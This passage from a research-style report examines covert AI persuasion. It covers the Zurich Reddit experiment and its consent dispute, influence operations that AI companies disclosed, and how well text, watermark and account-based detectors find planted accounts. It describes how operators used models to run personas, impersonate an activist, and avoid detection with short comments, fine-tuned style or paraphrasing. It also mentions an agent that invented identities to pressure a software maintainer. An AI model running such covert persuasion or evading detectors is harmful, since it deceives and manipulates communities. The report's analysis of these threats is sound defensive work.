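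The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the first week. In the laboratory, around 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the effect of the open conversation would still be about 0.14 after a month, or four times the effect of the hidden arguments. Fading therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

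Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is the best available evidence on ordinary chatbots, and it supports the earlier warnings that people's attention is hard to get. But if the 1-point effect is real, a chatbot with 10 million users could still change 100,000 answers to the policy question.

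### An invited debate and a private assistant

On the swimming-pool forum, the closest equivalent to the Zurich experiment would be a resident who posts, "I think we should keep the pool. Change my mind." She has chosen the topic, expects opposing arguments and intends to read them, so an operator only has to find her post. The closest equivalent to Kalla's experiment would be a resident who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails. The chatbot can argue for the sale only when she happens to ask about a related subject, such as council spending, and she has other tasks to finish.

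Neither group knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, but only the Reddit posters had invited people to try to change their minds. The Zurich result is therefore closer to a measure of how well a hidden persuader does once it has someone's full attention. Kalla's result also depends on how often the persuader gets that attention, which may be seldom if it waits for an opening.

The two experiments also used different measures. A delta records that a poster changed their view, but not by how much, while Kalla averaged the attitudes of everyone in a group, including people whose views did not change. Suppose that an AI comment moved 7.7% of the Reddit posters 10 points on a 100-point scale and the rest did not move. The average shift would be 0.77 points, or about 0.03 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, which is nearly the same as the effect of the hidden chatbot. A success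 rate several times the human one can therefore accompany a tiny average effect.

The Zurich team compared AI comments with human comments, while Kalla compared people who received hidden arguments with people who received none. Because human comments on the forum seldom earn a delta, an AI could easily outperform the average commenter and still change very few minds.

Most covert persuasion in a community would fall somewhere between these settings. A planted account can search for threads about the pool, as the Zurich accounts searched for suitable posts, instead of waiting for someone to raise the subject. But most members reading those threads have not asked anyone to change their minds. Many already have a position and would be reading to see what their neighbours think.

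Both experiments provide evidence about a single hidden persuader making an argument. They did not test synthetic consensus, since the Zurich accounts together left only about one comment per thread and so rarely appeared together, and Kalla's participants talked to one chatbot at a time. They also did not examine whether people give more weight to an account they have known for months.

### The dispute over consent

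The Zurich researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. People who know they are in a study, or who are paid to take part, may respond differently from people who suspect nothing. Ho reports that the researchers argued that only an unaware audience could show how members would respond to a real malicious operator. They also told the moderators that the setting was ethical because people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views.

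The moderators believed that the posters had asked for a discussion with people, and they would have refused permission if the team had asked. They said that they regularly help researchers who approach them first, and one told Retraction Watch that it was unacceptable to manipulate members instead of observing them. They feared that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments. Logan MacGregor, another moderator, said that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

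Other academics disagreed with the university's view that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. A loss of trust would also affect members who never encountered one of the accounts, and getting consent from individual posters would not address it. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community and forbid them to impersonate anyone in such forums.

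Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that a study's high social value can sometimes justify deception, even though informed consent is central to research ethics. On that view, whether the deception was justified depends largely on whether it was necessary, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The warning made no detectable difference, although the results do not rule out that it weakened the effect by as much as 6 points. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, 1,500 people talked to a chatbot about an issue, and disclosing its persuasive intent reduced its influence. That disclosure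 was far more revealing than a general warning because it quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its goal.

The Zurich team was therefore probably right that people respond differently when they know exactly what a persuader is trying to do. But people can knowingly take part in a study without being told that much. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from all their participants without telling them whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. Such a design can't reproduce a chance encounter on a forum, because participants know they are in an experiment, but it can measure much of what the Zurich team wanted to know without deceiving a community.

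The moderators preferred the method OpenAI had used, which was to test the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of discussions from r/changemyview, without posting anything. This protects members from manipulation, but the original posters never read the new arguments, so researchers cannot tell whether they would have awarded a delta.

The false identities are harder to defend than the secrecy about AI. The team could have measured how well a model argues without having an account claim to have survived a sexual assault. The team also made its results harder to interpret by allowing such claims without randomizing them. 404 Media found that the instructions for the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

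The university's ethics committee had anticipated some of these problems. The draft describes the study as approved, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. That advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead without informing anyone on the forum beforehand. The committee has since said that it will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

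## Operations found by AI companies, platforms and journalists

The Zurich researchers and Kalla could measure the results of the persuasion because they ran it themselves. Real operators do not publish their results, so the evidence about them comes from AI companies that banned their accounts, platforms that removed their posts, and journalists with sources in government. Since early 2025, these investigators have described more than a dozen operations that used language models. Most drew little or no response from real people, and those with the widest reach relied on radio, news outlets or a front organisation. None of the published accounts described here includes a measurement of whether anyone changed their mind.

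### What investigators can see

Operators often use a language model to plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its posts, so the company that runs the model may see an operation before it has published anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. But the company depends on platforms, other researchers and press reports to learn what happens to the posts after Claude writes them. It may also see only part of the planning, because operators sometimes use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

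Both companies rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further. The companies have given Category Four to operations that got material onto the radio or into the press, and Category Five to one that politicians commented on. The scale does not measure belief, so a post that spread widely but convinced nobody would rank above one that convinced every member of a small forum.

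The table lists the nine operations in Anthropic's report.

| Operation | What it produced | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Posts in batches of 50 | None beyond the fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| French advertising firm with targets on six continents | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and more than 300 X accounts | Little engagement with most of the content | Two |
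| Turkish firm targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers | No sign of spread into real communities | Two |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Impersonation, Instagram networks and AI-made spokespeople | Private conversations with real people; engagement with public posts unconfirmed | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | Three |
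| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Manuals, personas and posts in six languages | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards shared the content | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts, human-rights reports and UN testimony | Activity on several platforms, with no confirmed effect | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content and posts | Daily broadcasts, which local news outlets also carried | Four |
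| Editors working for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | From about 2,000 views of one post to material that went on air | Not rated |

A difference of one category may mean very little. The Malaysian and Bangladeshi operations both posted material on several platforms, and Anthropic found no evidence that either reached people beyond the channels carrying it. Anthropic still placed one in Category Two and the other in Category Three.

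### Personas for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of a model running personas as well as writing for them. A commercial service used Claude to manage more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each persona a political alignment. Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, and wrote any comments.

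Anthropic reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This figure measures the operation's output and reveals little about the response, because a persona engages with a real user whenever it likes or answers one of that user's posts, even if the user takes no notice. No post went viral, but the operator was not aiming for that and preferred long-term contact and moderate political views. An operation like this could influence some of the people it talked to without producing a popular post, but nobody measured whether this one did.

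Later services produced far more. The French firm LKM Company used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a different political slant for each audience, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants. More than 250 X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the rewritten stories. Some of the network's personas also followed its news accounts, which inflated their follower counts. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience.

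The Malaysian platform faked popularity more directly. Its dashboard let a user set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views in support of the sitting prime minister. Its records listed millions of views for another official, but these figures came from the operator's own software and Anthropic could not check them. Inflated view counts could work as social proof, as false up-votes did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, but only if real people see them and take them seriously. There is no evidence here that anyone did.

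In Kenya, a single user asked Claude to write posts that would look like spontaneous public comments. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same user ran the same process for retail brands, so this may have been ordinary marketing work with a political client. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had an audience. It concludes that they failed to reach or influence any real people, but its evidence cannot establish this, because someone can read a post without replying to it or sharing it.

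OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more campaigns, both probably run from China. In one, the operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these beside links to genuine news stories. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its accounts were connected to a network on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

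Most of the posts that OpenAI identified got little or no visible engagement. It rated the second campaign Category One and found no meaningful spread of the first beyond the operators' own activity. The operators were attacking OpenAI's product and the data centres it needs, which is a reason to be careful with its account of their motives, but its finding that they failed does not make the threat look bigger. OpenAI acknowledges that many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, so any growth in opposition to data centres during the campaign would not by itself show that the campaign had caused it.

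The data-centre group also tried to influence a former Chinese police officer in the United States who could reach an audience of his own. The group posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living there and encouraged him to criticise the country. If this tactic works, the operator does not need popular accounts, and the criticism comes from a real person. OpenAI does not report whether the messages affected what he said.

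### A real person's identity in private chats

In the case closest to a group chat with a planted member, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled movement opposed to Iran's government, and to its political front.

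The activist's contacts did take part in the conversations. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic does not say whether the recipients believed it or passed it on.

The operation was only in Category Two, which shows a weakness of the Breakout Scale for protecting communities. The scale gives higher ratings to operations that spread, and private conversations don't. Yet the laboratory trials found that models persuade better in conversation than through a single message, and the people in these conversations thought they were talking to someone they knew. They also faced a danger unrelated to persuasion, since the operators sorted people in Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

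### Radio, newspapers and a front organisation

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to turn talking points into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily. The operators also used Claude to draft staff contracts demanding loyalty to the president and Russia, and to score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic found that the operations that used state media had the widest genuine reach. One of the Russian editors, for example, used Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast, and at least one piece went on air.

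AI made these outlets' staff more productive. But the outlets had listeners and viewers before they used language models, so the size of their audience is not evidence that AI made them more persuasive. Anthropic could not determine how much of the state media's output had passed through Claude.

The same problem arises with the operation that OpenAI considers the most successful it has stopped. OpenAI calls it "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Russian operators ran a bogus research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

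OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, its first at that level, because politicians in several countries had commented publicly. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that in one case the operation contributed to public tension between Ukraine and Poland. This is evidence that powerful people paid attention to the operation, but much weaker evidence about AI's role in it. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by its employees.

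The operators' internal reports are also a poor guide to what they achieved, and someone who had only those reports could easily overestimate the operation's power. According to CNA, the operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for even if they had played no part. OpenAI could not confirm all of the operators' other claims.

OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", whose operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operation received a Category Four rating for the articles, while the comments attracted little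 engagement.

The contrast suggests that an editor's approval can give an operator access to readers who are hard to reach from a new account. But publication alone does not show that people read the articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the outlets as small to medium-sized, and the press accounts do not give readership figures.

Other operations also used front organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) disclosed a group of Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates published human-rights reports under the copied identity of a real Swiss organisation. Its operator also wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic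 lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among the trends it observed, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

### Agents that run the accounts

In most of these cases, people still published the material or set up the system that did. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Iran, China and two private Israeli companies had left more of this work to AI agents. In a reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers describe hundreds of agents that opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The operators had built the agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and run on private hardware, so no AI company could ban the users or read their requests.

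The story calls the campaigns crude. It gives an audience figure only for the Iranian one, whose accounts were followed by nearly 80,000 people in the first half of 2026. Those accounts posed as ordinary residents of major American cities, posted popular memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments.

That is a large following for invented people, but one person may have followed several of the accounts, and some followers may have been fake, as they were in the LKM network. Real followers may have come for the memes and ignored the politics. Even if all 80,000 were separate, real people and the posts had the 1-point effect Kalla estimated for the hidden chatbot, about 800 people would have given a different answer to a policy question.

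One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. A US security official told the Times that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which joined discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, says the company does not run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

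Sellek's version differs from the official's in another way. The Jerusalem Post, in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), reports that he said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and he said the agents were not very successful at attracting engagement. If he is right, the agents did not create the accounts themselves, although account creation by agents was supposed to be one of the new features of these campaigns.

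An independent analysis gives some reason for caution about that feature. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks influence operations, found in *More sophistication, less slop* that Russian and Chinese operators on X were mostly reusing old accounts and had not widely adopted agents to open new ones. It covers only X and those two countries, so it does not contradict the Times's account of Iran.

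Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with an experiment, but also with a company that wants to show clients it can start arguments, or to sell its services to either side. According to Ynet, Sellek said that the model chose its own subjects and wording, and that in hindsight IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts and said that its automatic systems had removed most of them. Whatever the company's motive, the activity was covert persuasion by the definition used here, because the accounts hid both the AI and its operator from the Israelis who argued with them.

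In the AISI evaluation described earlier, nobody had asked the agent to invent the identities it used to pressure a software maintainer. The agent was trying to get one decision from one person, so it is clear that it failed. Campaigns that target public opinion rarely have outcomes that are so easy to check. The community was also tiny, so a measure of reach such as the Breakout Scale would rate the incident very low, even though a few fake identities could make up a large share of the discussion there.

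### Why evidence of impact is missing

The simplest reading of these cases is that language models are good at producing posts but not at getting people to read them. This fits the doubts Simon and others have raised about whether models that persuade people in experiments also influence people outside them. The LKM network had nearly 9,000 articles and hundreds of accounts, but most of its material got almost no reaction. Kalla's result is consistent with this, as is the failure to detect any effect of Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter.

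The opposing argument is that investigators mainly see operations that were careless or had already failed. Many of the operators in Anthropic's report were careless. The Iranian users hid their location from the company's systems but told Claude where they worked. LKM's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The Bangladeshi operator named his program "fake_news_3.py". Someone who runs a private model on private hardware, varies the wording and uses few accounts would leave far less evidence for investigators to find.

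The record of known operations could understate how often operations succeed. Suppose 90 of 100 operations are careless and have no audience, and the other 10 are careful and have a large one. If investigators catch 80% of the careless operations and 10% of the careful ones, they will know of 72 failures and one success. Successful operations would then make up about 1% of known cases but 10% of all cases.

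One case came to light through a leak rather than through its posts. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents indicated that it was using generative AI to study people's social media profiles and build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They support the argument that outsiders miss some activity, but do not show that this activity is effective. A company's description of its own product also deserves the same suspicion as the Russian operators' reports.

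Selection can also make the known operations look more effective than is typical. An operation that reaches politicians or gathers 80,000 followers attracts investigators because it has succeeded. AI companies then choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. The typical operation it caught may therefore have achieved even less than the published cases. In several of those cases, Anthropic stopped the operators before they could build an audience, so their low engagement is weak evidence of what they would have achieved otherwise.

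Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts on X for each of Russia and China, with no major increase from 2024 to 2026, while the number of posts fell by half. AI may not have produced the expected increase, or the operators may have moved some of their work to accounts that the company cannot recognise. Its figures would look much the same in either case.

To tell the two explanations apart, investigators need a way to find operations that does not depend on the operators being careless or successful. A platform could choose accounts at random from political discussions and check each one's login and device records. If one account in 500 were planted and the checks worked perfectly, an audit of 10,000 accounts would find about 20. If those accounts had as few readers as the ones investigators normally catch, the doubters would probably be right. If they had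 far more readers, the known cases would be misleading. Leaks, defectors and court cases could provide a similar test on a smaller scale if someone checked the operators' claims against the platform's records.

Investigators could also compare lists to estimate how many operations they are missing. Suppose that AI companies find 30 operations and platforms, working separately, find 40. If 24 are on both lists, the AI companies have found 60% of the platforms' cases, which suggests a total of about 50. If only three are on both lists, the same calculation gives 400. But the lists are not independent. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, for example, and a careful operator may evade both kinds of investigator. Both problems would tend to make the estimate too low.

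Even a large hidden audience would not prove that anyone had changed their mind. To test that, researchers would need the platform's records of who saw the planted posts, and would have to compare what those people believed afterwards with what similar people who had not seen the posts believed. The comparison would be most convincing if users saw the posts at random, for instance because the platform was already testing two versions of its ranking system on randomly chosen users. A clear difference in opinion would show that the operation had worked. If many real people paid attention to an operation for months and the two groups' opinions still did not differ, it would be much harder to argue that its effects had gone undetected.

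## Tests of detecting AI from its text or its account

Investigators found many of the known operations because an AI company could read the operators' requests or because the operators were careless. Moderators normally see only an account's posts and public profile. The best detectors now recognise long AI-written texts almost without error, but they do much worse on short comments and on live platforms. Planted accounts are also probably so rare that even a good detector can flag more genuine members than planted ones.

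### Human readers

Most people cannot tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers read academic excerpts. They recognised 57% of the AI-written excerpts and wrongly attributed 36% of the human-written ones to AI.

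Short posts are no easier to identify as AI-written. In *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), 250 people judged whether posts were real posts from X or AI imitations. They were right 61% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the imitations, and 54% of the time when a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on real posts wrote them. So it is unsurprising that no member of r/changemyview had suggested that an AI wrote the Zurich team's comments.

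Experience helps people recognise AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who often write and edit with language models can do so accurately, although its expert group had only five members, all of whom had passed a test of this skill. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and chose which one an AI had written. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at knowing when they were unsure. But a moderator's task is harder than choosing between two texts, because a thread may contain no AI-written posts.

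### Classifiers on long texts

Some text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. Other detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers that learn the differences from large collections of human and AI writing. People can now also ask a general-purpose model whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

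*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 36,427 documents, such as essays, news articles and stories, averaging about 750 words. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A co-author works for Pangram's maker, but the results hardly favour the company, since general-purpose models did as well and one cost less than a tenth as much to run.

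A detector can get a perfect score on a small test and still wrongly flag many people on a large forum. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 of them. On a forum of 10,000 people, that rate would mean about 150 false accusations. By the same reasoning, the upper limit on Pangram's rate of false accusations in the larger test is about 0.03%, or three people on that forum.

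A high catch rate can be misleading if a detector also labels too much human text as AI. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors and found that Originality.ai, a commercial product, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. Pangram came first with a score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero with 0.909.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has a list of which texts AI wrote to check detectors against. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and the two disagreed about 118 of them. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. One tool must have been wrong each time, but the comparison cannot establish which.

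### Classifiers on short comments

A short comment contains fewer clues to AI authorship than a longer text, and informal language can make the usual clues unreliable. *CrisisFake* (2026) warns that statistical patterns that identify AI in essays or news may be weak or reversed in short posts. It also cites evidence that a detector's performance depends on which platform its training examples came from.

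*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested several openly available detectors on texts cut to 50 words. The share of AI texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%, while it continued to flag about 1% of human texts. RADAR's catch rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars was stable at every length. Whether a short comment is flagged can therefore depend mainly on which detector the moderator uses.

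Detection accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. Dawkins and colleagues tested GPTZero on equal numbers of human and AI posts about controversial topics. It was right 94.5% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the AI posts from a description of a topic and a stance, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the AI posts came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on real posts. Even a classifier trained on that version's own posts was only 72% accurate, and defenders would seldom have such examples. Both detectors and models have changed since 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. They show, however, that a detector that works well on a model's ordinary style may be less accurate when the model writes in the style of a particular community.

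Length varies between communities too. The Zurich team's comments had a median of 226 words, which gives a detector much more text to analyze than a one-line reply in a group chat.

### Watermarks

A company can build a hidden signal, called a watermark, into the text its model writes. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) gives altered word frequencies as an example. Suppose a secret rule puts half of all words on a list, and the company adjusts the model so that listed words make up 70% of its text instead of 50%. A 200-word post by the model would contain about 140 listed words. A person writing without the list would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million posts, so anyone with the rule could identify the AI's post with near certainty.

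In a 20-word reply, the model would use about 14 words from the watermark's list, and a person would use at least that many almost 6% of the time. A watermark's maker can calculate such error rates in advance, which is an advantage, but the watermark needs enough text to work.

Watermark detection works only if the model's maker has added a watermark and lets others check for it. Yang and Menczer cite tests in which paraphrasing a watermarked text made it much harder to identify, and they note that watermarks may not survive in openly available models. Several of the agent-run campaigns reported in 2026 used such models. In Salon, Menczer still urges AI companies and platforms to adopt watermarks more aggressively. Watermarks could help identify text from the large commercial services, which many operators in the known cases used, but the absence of a watermark would not show that a person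 wrote a post.

### An account's age, timing and history

Other detectors examine the account's age, its followers, how complete its profile is, and how often and how regularly it posts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns an account's history into a string of letters, one for each original post, repost or reply, and measures how far a compression program can shrink it. An account with mechanical habits produces a repetitive string, which shrinks more.

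*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared account features with text as ways to detect bots among 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.977 for account features alone, 0.830 for text alone, and 0.981 for the two together. When Katyal changed the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their use of links, hashtags and capital letters, the AUC for text fell, while the AUC for account features barely changed.

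The comparison is not a fair test of text-based detection, because that classifier was given only a short biography and one post per account, and it counted features such as links without analysing the writing. The human accounts were also unusual. About 46% had a verified badge, and they typically had around 10,000 followers, compared with about 175 for the bots. A human newcomer to the town forum would look more like one of the bots.

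The collection also predates modern language models, since its account ages are calculated to the start of 2018. Katyal acknowledges that features such as age would fail on accounts that an operator had stolen or kept active for years. IntelEye's co-founder said that his company had bought its accounts. Platforms can also use private records, but Reddit's filters still missed more than a third of the Zurich accounts.

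### The fox8 network

In 2023, Yang and Menczer tested both kinds of detector on a real network, and both failed. At the suggestion of two Twitter users, they had searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts were probably not bots, since 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people who were posting or sharing something ChatGPT had written.

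But some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts with such links and named the network after fox8.news. This was the cryptocurrency network that Menczer later described in Salon. Its accounts used stolen photographs and had only 74 followers on average. Most were more than seven years old, which would have counted in their favour with a detector that treats age as a good sign.

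Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text showed that an AI model had written them. Of these, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful, which the operator had evidently not checked for. Without these mistakes, Yang and Menczer might never have noticed the network.

Botometer, then a leading bot detector, uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and contacts. It rated almost all the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets whose text identified the author as an AI. OpenAI's detector gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the network's other tweets ranged from very low to very high.

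Averaging OpenAI's scores over all of an account's tweets worked better. Yang and Menczer tested this on the 1,140 fox8 accounts and an equal number of human accounts, and chose the threshold that separated them best. The F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means catching every bot and flagging no people.

They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely attribute to a language model. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, and the threshold was 52.7.

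### Newer detectors on the same accounts

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that OpenAI later withdrew its detector as unreliable. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in existing discussions, then trained detectors on pairs of real and AI-written messages.

| Test | Best AUC of the new detectors |
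|---|---|
| Single messages of the kind used in training | 0.969 |
| Single fox8 tweets | 0.722 |
| Whole fox8 accounts, averaged over their tweets | 0.989 |

Older detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on single fox8 tweets, so 0.722 is an improvement but still weak. The account score is much higher because averaging across tweets partly cancels out the errors on individual ones. With one of the new detectors, 20 messages per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. Averaging would help less if a person wrote most of an account's posts and used AI only for the persuasive ones.

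Wang and colleagues, who combine text with behaviour, report 98.46% accuracy on the fox8 collection and 97.50% on a collection of simulated bots. They trained their classifier on accounts from the same collections, which makes the task easier. The human accounts in fox8 had posted years before ChatGPT existed, while the bots mostly discussed cryptocurrency in 2023, so a classifier could label many of them correctly by recognising the topic or the period. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found a similar problem in its own detector, which had learned features specific to the AI texts in its training data rather than features of AI writing in general.

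This objection applies less to Trokhymovych and colleagues, whose detectors were not trained on the fox8 accounts. But they point out that these bots used 2023 models and revealed themselves as bots, so detectors that do well on them may do worse on newer bots. A better test would repeat Yang and Menczer's experiment on random live accounts and use platform records to show which flagged accounts were really planted.

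### How many flagged accounts are planted

Suppose 100 of the town forum's 10,000 accounts are planted, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine accounts. These rates are realistic for a laboratory test. Katyal's account classifier caught 89% of bots, and its published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of people.

- The detector flags 90% of the 100 planted accounts, which is 90.
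- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine accounts, which is 495.
- In total it flags 585 accounts, and 90 / 585 is about 15%.

About 85% of the flagged accounts therefore belong to genuine members, and the detector still misses 10 planted ones. In Katyal's test, 93% of the flagged accounts were bots, but only because bots made up 43% of the collection, compared with 1% of the forum's accounts.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 10 genuine accounts instead of 495, and 90% of the roughly 100 accounts it flags are planted. The table adds some less favourable cases.

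| Planted accounts in 10,000 | Catch rate | False positive rate | Planted accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Planted share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.1% | 30 | about 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

When planted accounts are rare, lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching more of them. If the first detector caught all 100 planted accounts but still flagged 5% of genuine ones, the share of flagged accounts that were planted would rise only from 15% to 17%. Even with the detector that has a 0.1% false positive rate, about half the accounts flagged would be genuine on a forum with only 10 planted accounts.

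A low error rate per comment can also produce a high error rate per account. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human comments and its errors are independent, a member who has written 200 comments has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If all 9,900 genuine members of a forum had written that many, treating one flagged comment as proof would lead the forum to accuse about 1,800 of them. This is another reason to average scores over an account's history.

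### People who are wrongly flagged

Detectors make more errors on some people's writing than on others'. Dawkins and colleagues warn that false positive rates may be higher for some demographic groups and for people with different language skills. The very low error rates that Desai and colleagues reported are for English texts only. The best single-message detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained had an AUC of at least 0.93 in 16 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

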